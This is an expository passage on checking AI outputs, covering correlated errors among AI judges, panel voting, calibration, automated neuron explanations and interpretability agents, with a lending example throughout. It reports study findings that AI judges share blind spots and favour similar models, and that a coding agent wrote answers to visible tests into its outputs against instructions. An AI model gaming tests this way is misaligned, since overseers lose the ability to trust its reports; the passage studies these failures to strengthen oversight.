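The last step of the proof also has a gap. It treats the expert's reply as the product of "the same epistemic process" as the agent's claim, but two statements can be of the same type without coming from the same process. Two doctors' diagnoses are both opinions, for example, but a patient can still learn something from the second. The justification would be circular only if the grounds for trusting the expert depended on the agent, and the assumptions don't require that. The argument does establish that such software can give a claim unearned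 status, which is a serious fault even when the justification isn't circular.

### Can a better model help?

The paper's strongest conclusion is that replacing the expert with a more capable model would not solve the problem. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that even an ideal language model produces propositions, not observations. Their conclusion follows from their definition of support, under which a step in an argument adds support only if it introduces a new observation or a new rule of inference whose correctness someone has established externally. They exclude "stochastic generation", the way language models produce text, from such rules. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) similarly argues that larger models become more fluent and convincing without gaining any access to the facts.

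One objection is that a checker with a known low error rate provides evidence whatever kind of thing it is. A nurse can rely on a blood-glucose meter, for example, without knowing its chemistry. An "observer" can also be wrong. The lender's database, which Romanchuk and Bondar would class as one, may contain an income with a missing digit and a default that belongs to somebody else.

They could reply that in this case the support comes from whoever measured the error rate, not from the model. That seems right, but it concedes most of the point, because a better model does help once someone has shown by outside means that it is better.

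Romanchuk and Bondar's complaint about labels still holds despite the objection. Software that records every reply as an observation will treat an excellent judge and a useless one alike, and the officer will see the same green tick for both. An error rate, like any track record, also does not give a reason for a particular decision. In the audit that Romanchuk and Bondar imagine, an investigator asks why the system made its decision and learns that the expert tool recommended it. When the investigator asks what observations supported the recommendation, the only answer is "patterns in model weights".

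### What the error rates imply

Suppose the lender has the judge check its decisions instead of its paragraphs, and 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. The judge passes 95% of the 900 right decisions, which is 855. If it also passes 10% of the wrong ones, the officer sees 865 green ticks, of which 10, or 1.2%, are on wrong decisions. The tick is therefore strong evidence that a decision is right, since 10% of decisions would be wrong without the check.

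In general, if a share w of decisions is wrong, and the judge passes a share a of the right ones and misses a share m of the wrong ones, the proportion of passed decisions that are wrong is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)a).

If m equals a, this reduces to w, and a tick is no evidence that a decision is right, however often the judge gives one. A judge that misses 80% of wrong decisions is close to that point. It passes 80 of them along with the 855 right ones, so 8.6% of its ticks are mistaken. Replacing this judge with the one that misses 10% cuts the share of mistaken ticks from 8.6% to 1.2%, although both judges are language models and produce only "propositions". The conclusion that better models cannot help is therefore false as a claim about evidence.

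The worse judge agrees with the lender's decisions more often, passing 935 out of 1,000 against 865 for the better judge. A lender that assessed its judges by how often they agreed with its own system would pick the worse one.

A second judge may help a lot or not at all, depending on how much its errors overlap with the first judge's. In the table, a decision gets a tick only if every judge passes it.

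| Checking arrangement | Right decisions passed | Wrong decisions passed | Share of passed decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One judge that misses 80% | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| One judge that misses 10% | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| That judge and a copy that repeats its verdicts | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| That judge and another that misses half of what it missed | 812 | 5 | 0.6% |
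| That judge and an equally good independent one | 812 | 1 | 0.12% |

The copy adds no evidence, like Wittgenstein's extra newspaper. The independent judge misses 10% of the wrong decisions that got past the first judge, just as it misses 10% of wrong decisions overall, so only one in 1,000 gets through. The judge in the row above might also miss 10% overall, and would look just as good if the lender tested it alone. But it misses far more of the wrong decisions that got past the first judge, so five times as many get through. A lender with two judges therefore needs to know how often they miss the same cases, which researchers have begun to measure for real models.

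Extra judges also delay more correct decisions. With one judge, 45 correct decisions fail to get approval, and with two independent judges, about 88 do. If people review every decision that isn't approved, the second judge adds to their work.

These percentages also depend on the mix of cases. Among applicants close to the cut-off, perhaps 30% of decisions are wrong. Even if the better judge performed just as well on these cases, 4.3% of the decisions it approved would be wrong, instead of 1.2%. It might well perform worse, because close cases tend to be harder.

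This arithmetic takes the miss rate as given. To estimate it, the lender needs many decisions that it knows are wrong. If the judge catches all of 30 known errors, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. How the lender identifies the errors matters even more than how many it has.

Suppose the lender checks the judge that misses 80% of wrong decisions against answers from another language model with much the same blind spots. Of the 100 wrong decisions in the test, the other model recognises only 22, including all 20 that the judge catches, and it labels the remaining 978 decisions right. By these answers, the judge has missed two wrong decisions out of 22, or 9%, and only two of the 935 decisions the judge approved are wrong, when in fact 80 are. The lender would conclude that it had an excellent judge, and testing another 10,000 decisions in the same way would only make it more confident.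 It can find the real miss rate only by using cases whose right answers it knows in some other way, for instance from a public register or because it planted the errors itself.

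## Whether AI judges make the same mistakes as the systems they judge

Engineers wanted to know how often separate checks fail together long before anyone used language models as judges. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

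Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

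The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused the faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

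They tested only one small problem, and concluded that the usual theory could overestimate the reliability of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions could still bring useful gains even if they weren't independent. The same may be true of AI judges, so it matters how many errors they share.

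### Measuring shared errors

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because it mostly reflects how accurate they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 81% of questions just because both are right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time.

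This measure does not show how often both models are wrong about the same question in the first place. It is also no use for yes-or-no decisions, where two models that are both wrong must agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers both kinds of overlap:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages the result over all questions. The agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy is

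c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)r,

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and r is the chance of picking the same wrong answer at random, which is one third with four options. A κ of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a positive κ means that they agree more.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40, with the same wrong answer on about 13, so the expected agreement, c_exp, would be about 0.65. Now suppose both are right on 700 and both wrong on 100, with the same wrong answer on 60. The observed agreement, c_obs, is then 0.76, and κ is about 0.31. Agreement is only 11 points higher than chance, but the models make more than four times as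 many identical mistakes. If one model judged the other by comparing answers, it would accept 60 wrong answers instead of about 13.

### How often models agree when they are wrong

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The chance rate was lower there because most questions had ten options.

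Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also agreed more often, even when their makers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, so a lender that buys a better judge and a better explanation model may get two models that share more of their remaining errors. The better judge can still pass fewer wrong answers overall. For example, if the number of questions both models got wrong fell by half, while the share of those on which they gave the same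 wrong answer rose from 40% to 60%, the judge would pass a quarter fewer wrong answers.

### Judges prefer models like themselves

Both teams then examined what happens when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

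Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama scored 51%.

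All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its capability. Still, a lender that let its judge choose between two explanation models might well get the one whose mistakes the judge was worse at catching.

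### A different kind of judge

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones and asked whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. (This is Delip Rao, not the Rao of the complexity gap theorem.) They used two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language model can reason in words before it answers.

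Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and the Decider with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, of material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot conversations. The judgments came from nine test sets, seven of which mostly used a scale of several levels. From each of these seven, they took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The language models repeated Jev's answer 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, this would have happened about 50% of the time, even after allowing for general habits such as marking harshly. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

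Jev's errors overlapped with the language models' errors more than expected on all seven test sets, and the Decider's did on all but the learners' essays. Even on those essays, the language models were wrong in every case where the Decider made its most confident errors, but they often chose an even lower mark than it did.

This is an imperfect test of whether a different design helps, because the judges may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar material. Perplexity built the Decider from a Qwen language model, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which is related to Luna, to label some of the examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

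Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated an arrangement in which a decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to one of these language models. This often saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision model. Even with the most favourable settings, the arrangement was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

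### Changes that judges fail to register

AI judges miss some mistakes because their verdicts barely respond to the features that make them mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges from seven companies on small edits to claims, mostly by asking whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, formatting or word order, while others made the claim broader or more certain-sounding. Three people labelled each pair of claims without knowing which was edited, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority read as intended.

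A judge that changed its verdict at random would react to many of the important edits by luck. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues set each judge's pass mark so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 32% of the important ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the important edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9%.

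On average, the judges changed their verdict 26% of the time when an edit made a claim more certain, compared with 38% when an edit made it cover more cases. All seven judges showed this gap. The rate was lowest, at 21%, when the edit removed a hedge such as "may". In a refusal letter, that edit could turn "your card balances may have lowered your score" into "your card balances lowered your score". The applicant might then pay off her cards when the real problem was her postcode. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the judges missed the same edits, but since judges from seven different companies all have this weakness, a judge from an eighth probably would too.

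### Panels and mixed families

A lender might use a panel of judges so that the others can outvote any one judge's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three of the four tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

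Kohli estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is zero, nine judges are worth nine votes. On the first task φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Task | Votes the panel is worth | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
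|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choose the likelier of two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choose the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, the nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. An officer who sees nine approvals therefore has good reason to be more confident, but far less confident than nine independent opinions would justify.

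The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. On the first task, the average judge's accuracy was 67.5%, so a lender that would otherwise pick a judge at random would gain about 4.5 points by using all nine. Kohli also tried more complex ways to combine the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight. Of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

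Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. On the first task, the error correlation averaged 0.39 between judges from different companies and was about 0.44 between judges from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each company was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

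*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten judges whose parameters are public, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore helps, but the lender would still pay for ten judges and get only as much evidence as three or four independent ones would provide.

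### Calibrating judges on human labels

The lender could instead compare its judge's verdicts with human labels to learn how often the judge's approvals are correct. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for every combination of judge and model, because a judge's error rate depends on which model it is judging. A judge that the lender tested on one explanation model might wrongly approve far more explanations from another.

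Calibration takes a lot of human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting for its bias can at most halve the number of correct labels needed. If the lender needed 2,000 labelled paragraphs to measure its explanation model's error rate without a judge, it would still need at least 1,000 with such a judge.

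The human labels may also measure the wrong thing. In MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons, people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program could predict 67% of these choices from surface features such as length and punctuation, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without checking whether a reply was true. If the lender asked its staff which paragraph of reasons they preferred, it might calibrate the judge to favour good writing. It would learn more by having them change the applicant's postcode, rerun the scoring model, and label the paragraph according to the result.

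### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Flawed test questions may account for some agreement in error. Suppose two models make independent errors, and each gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. They will both miss about ten questions, and give the same wrong answer to about three of those. If the test also includes 20 questions that both models answer correctly but whose answer key is wrong, they will have about 30 joint errors, with the same answer on about 23. Agreement in error rises from about 33% to 77%, although the models share no real mistakes beyond those expected by chance.

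Faulty answer keys could also make agreement appear to rise with accuracy, because they account for a growing share of recorded mistakes as models make fewer real ones. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the trend in their data and found only a slight effect, but that check did not directly test for wrong keys. The exact leaderboard percentages therefore deserve some caution.

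Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect, and Kohli's data give some idea of its size. For comparison with the AI judges, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the 100 labels for each item. The simulated people had only the items in common, yet ten of them were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity alone evidently produces a good deal of overlap. It probably doesn't explain all the overlap among the nine AI judges, because they were worth only about half as many votes. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI judges were worth just 2.67 votes.

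Human raters also disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident errors by Jev that Rao and Callison-Burch examined in test sets with several raters per item. The raters were unanimous on the other ten. Knight and Leveson's result is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because whether three points lie on a line has a definite answer.

An ambiguous policy is a different problem for the lender from a blind spot shared by the scoring model and the judge, but the officer sees the same green tick in both cases. If the lending policy requires "steady income" without saying whether seasonal work counts, the model and the judge may both exclude it. The judge would then approve refusals that the lender never intended. Another judge would probably exclude seasonal work too, so the lender would do better to rewrite the policy.

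## AI systems that explain the insides of other AI systems

An AI judge that reads only the explanation model's paragraph cannot find out what happened inside the scoring model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability as the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Many interpretability researchers study a model's internal parts directly and try to work out what each one does.

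AI models have far too many parts for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 307,200 parts called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every word or piece of a word in a text. At ten minutes a neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 25 years to label them all, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. Researchers therefore use AI models for much of the labelling, so researchers also need a way to check the labels.

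### Scoring a description of a neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method that uses GPT-4, now several generations old, to label neurons and check the labels.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to | A model's judgement |
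| GPT-4 reads the description and some unmarked passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word | A model's judgement |
| A program runs GPT-2 XL on the same passages and records the real activations | A measurement |
| A program calculates how closely the predictions match the real activations | Arithmetic |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example of a description that linked a neuron to movies, characters and entertainment.

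The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

Here aᵢ is the real activation on word i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to years. On "By 1959 Castro had taken Cuba", the neuron's real activation is 8 on "1959", 4 on "Cuba" and zero elsewhere, while GPT-4 predicts 10 on "1959" and zero elsewhere. The score is 0.88, even though the description misses "Cuba".

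Unlike a judge's approval, this score includes a measurement that can show GPT-4 is wrong. If GPT-4 describes a neuron wrongly and then makes predictions that fit its description, the real activations will usually differ from those predictions and the score will be low. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those that people wrote. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

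But GPT-4 still writes the descriptions and makes the predictions. If it uses a phrase in an unusual sense in a description and reads it the same way when predicting, the score may be high even though the phrase would mislead a person.

### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron explanations from GPT-4 that had scored at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week failed to activate on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences.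 Among these 300, explanations with higher scores were no more accurate than those with lower scores.

The choice of passages helps explain this. Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the test passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, five random passages will include it in only about one test in 200, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

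The order of the test passages can also reveal the answers. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons from the 2023 release, whose files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Somebody could therefore outscore GPT-4 without reading any of the descriptions, although GPT-4 itself did not see the passages in that order and so could not have used this rule.

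More recent methods have a similar weakness. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a model's activity as a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. To score a feature's description, a language model may read passages with some words marked and decide whether the marked words fit. Chen analysed stored tests of this kind for 500 features on the public website Neuronpedia. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle word. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word had a mark was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models were right 83.8% of the time. (The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its software. With the least certain marks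 placed at random instead, the rule's figure fell to 88.0%.)

Chen did not find that this had put the features in the wrong order, although the test used only 49 features and one scoring model. The advice is to compare each score with the best score achievable without the description, and with the score after shuffling the descriptions among features. On passages without the giveaway, Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested as a judge, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was evidently using the descriptions.

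Even a description that predicts activations well may not reveal anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the usual scoring methods to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and in many settings the scores were similar to those for trained models. A feature of an untrained network can presumably still respond to particular words, because different words produce different numbers inside the network, and a language model can then describe the pattern.

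### From activity to effects

Part of the lender's scoring model might activate more strongly for applicants from certain postcodes without affecting the score, since later parts of the model may not use its output. OpenAI acknowledged as a limitation that its method related a neuron's activity to the input text without considering how that activity affected later parts of the model.

Researchers can test whether neurons carry a piece of information by changing their activations. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completed correctly. They then reran the prompt, replacing the activations of some neurons with those recorded for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, any information they carry about the year does not affect the answer in this task.

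They tried this with tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better on every task, so more effective neurons did exist. But it took hundreds of neurons to change an answer reliably, and no single neuron the researchers tried could do it. GPT-4's explanations may therefore have failed partly because a single neuron is too small a unit to have its own function.

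### An agent that looked like an expert

Researchers have since turned from single neurons to circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that people had already located. Many of the components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one.

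The agent could see which words a head attended to and which next word its output favoured. It could also replace a component's output with that component's output on a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed. After each round of experiments, it proposed several hypotheses and designed further tests. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to have the same function.

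Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses by human experts. One analysis concerned sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Others concerned acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object was in which box. A GPT-5 judge matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit, and the explanation counted as correct if the judge chose the right description.

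By this standard, the agent looked competitive with the experts, although it did not consistently match them. A simpler system, in which Claude explained each component in one go from a fixed set of experimental results, also looked competitive. Either the agent's experiments added little or the grading, which considered only the final explanation, could not detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the agent designed sensible tests. For instance, it replaced Mary and John with a company and its client to see whether a head's behaviour depended on people's names.

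The agent may also have known some of the answers already. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit, Claude listed its components by number and described their published roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of having memorised the same work. Claude could also guess a mechanism close to the published one for the circuit that tracked objects in boxes. This was not obvious from the agent's reports, which mostly used different terms from the papers and contained some mistakes.

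To test how much the Claude agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. This should have made little difference if the agent had been reciting the published paper. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit fell substantially once scrambled results exceeded 70% of the mixture, so memory cannot fully explain the agent's success. Below that level accuracy changed little, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

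### The experts' labels

The experts' labels were not a reliable standard either. One published analysis of Pythia-160M, a small language model, labelled an attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most strongly to the previous word in only 42% of them.

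The label is not simply false, because 42% is far above chance in a passage of any length, and the label came from a study of one particular task. But somebody who relied on it would expect the wrong behaviour more than half the time. An agent that reported the inconsistency would also lose marks for disagreeing with the experts, even though its description was more accurate. The researchers also found that several heads in the circuit for objects in boxes did not always behave as the published account described.

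A lender that compared its judge with its own experts could have the same problem. When the judge and an expert disagree about what a part of the scoring model does, neither opinion is enough to settle the question.

### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of parameters that determines which words it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. The "distance" between the heads is the average of the two changes over 40 examples.

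A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits that the researchers tested this way.

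| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems did better than chance on all five circuits, but on three they scored well below the experts, a gap that the comparison with published descriptions had largely hidden. The experts' own scores were also low, given a maximum of 1.

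Exchanging the heads is an outside check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the judgement of the system under test or of one like it. Suppose a published paper wrongly assigns two heads the same job, and both Claude and GPT-5 learned this from the paper. Claude will repeat the mistake and GPT-5 will approve it. GPT-5's approval adds little because it would probably have approved the claim whether or not the paper was right. But if exchanging the heads changes the model's predictions, that result does not depend on anything Claude or GPT-5 has read.

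People still have to decide which components to exchange, which examples to use, and how small a change to treat as no change. The result is also evidence only about the grouping. If Claude groups two heads correctly but describes what they do incorrectly, they will still pass the test. Two heads that barely affect the output might pass too. Haklay and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

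An intervention checks a description only if it tests what the description predicts. If the lender's explanation model describes a component as carrying the applicant's postcode, an analyst could replace that component's activity with its activity for an otherwise identical applicant who lives elsewhere. If the description is correct, the score should change as if the applicant had moved. Changing the postcode on the application would show whether the postcode affects the score, but not whether this component is responsible.

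### Agents that do not run the test

An agent that can intervene may not do so, or may do it badly. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits with 163 components. The networks came from short programs that specified what each component did, so the correct answers did not depend on an expert's interpretation. The researchers left out the Mary-and-John circuit because agents might have memorised it.

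Their system made the agent observe a component, propose a role for it and then test the proposal by intervening. The agent later assigned the component one of five labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most labels right, at 79%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations but had more trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests were often incomplete.

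The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that could organise the work as it liked. Claude Code intervened on the network in 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly as often as the structured system, in 76.7% of cases. A grader who saw only those descriptions would not have known that about half were produced without a causal test.

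Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model, and got different results. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had produced the best-rated explanations on the small circuits, but here it often misidentified signals that only accompanied the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but the lender should still be wary of choosing an interpretability agent by its results on artificial circuits. Khan and colleagues recommend using such agents to assist human researchers and keeping failed or incomplete tests visible for people to review.

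### Models that AI agents can read

Developers can design a model that is easy to read instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. They have traditionally designed such models for human readers, but in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed models for AI agents to read. The models predict a number from a table of data, much as a lender's scoring model does.

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, repeatedly rewrote a model to improve both its accuracy and its readability. Each model printed a text description of itself, and the readability score measured how well GPT-4o could answer questions about the model from that text alone. The questions included what the model would predict for given inputs and what input would produce a given prediction. A program could compute the correct answers by running the model or using the formula behind the test data, so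 the score did not depend on how clear GPT-4o judged the text to be.

The coding agent could see 43 of the 200 tests, and the researchers hid the other 157. One of the new models, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, the best existing model. GPT-4o passed 71% of the hidden tests on HingeEBM, compared with 17% on TabPFN. But some models did well on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones. The coding agent had often written the answers to the visible tests into the model's description, although its instructions forbade this.

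A description that is easier to read may be less faithful. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but keeps a more exact formula for its predictions. Suppose such a model deducts 10 points for each $1,000 of card balances up to $5,000 and 30 points for each $1,000 above that, but prints an average of 15 points per $1,000. For an applicant who owes $8,000, the printed slope gives a deduction of 120 points, but the model deducts 140. If the applicant missed the cut-off by 10 points, someone relying on the description would conclude that the lender should have approved her.

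Singh and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well their tests measure readability for people. Many of the new models are deliberately compact, which should help human readers too. But some of the tests involve 20 inputs, and others require working backwards from a prediction, which is likely to be harder for an officer than for GPT-4o. Lage's participants had difficulty saying whether changing one fact would change an answer, even with much simpler rules. The lender could test this by giving its officers the same descriptions and questions, with twelve minutes to answer. If they fail where GPT-4o passes, they will need an AI system to explain the model to them, and someone will have to check its explanations.

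## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

Some checks give the same result however an AI model rates the work. Examples include swapping two attention heads and phoning the bank that reported a default. The strictest is a formal proof, which a simple program can check line by line. Mathematicians began to need such proofs when computers started producing arguments too long for anyone to read.

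### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

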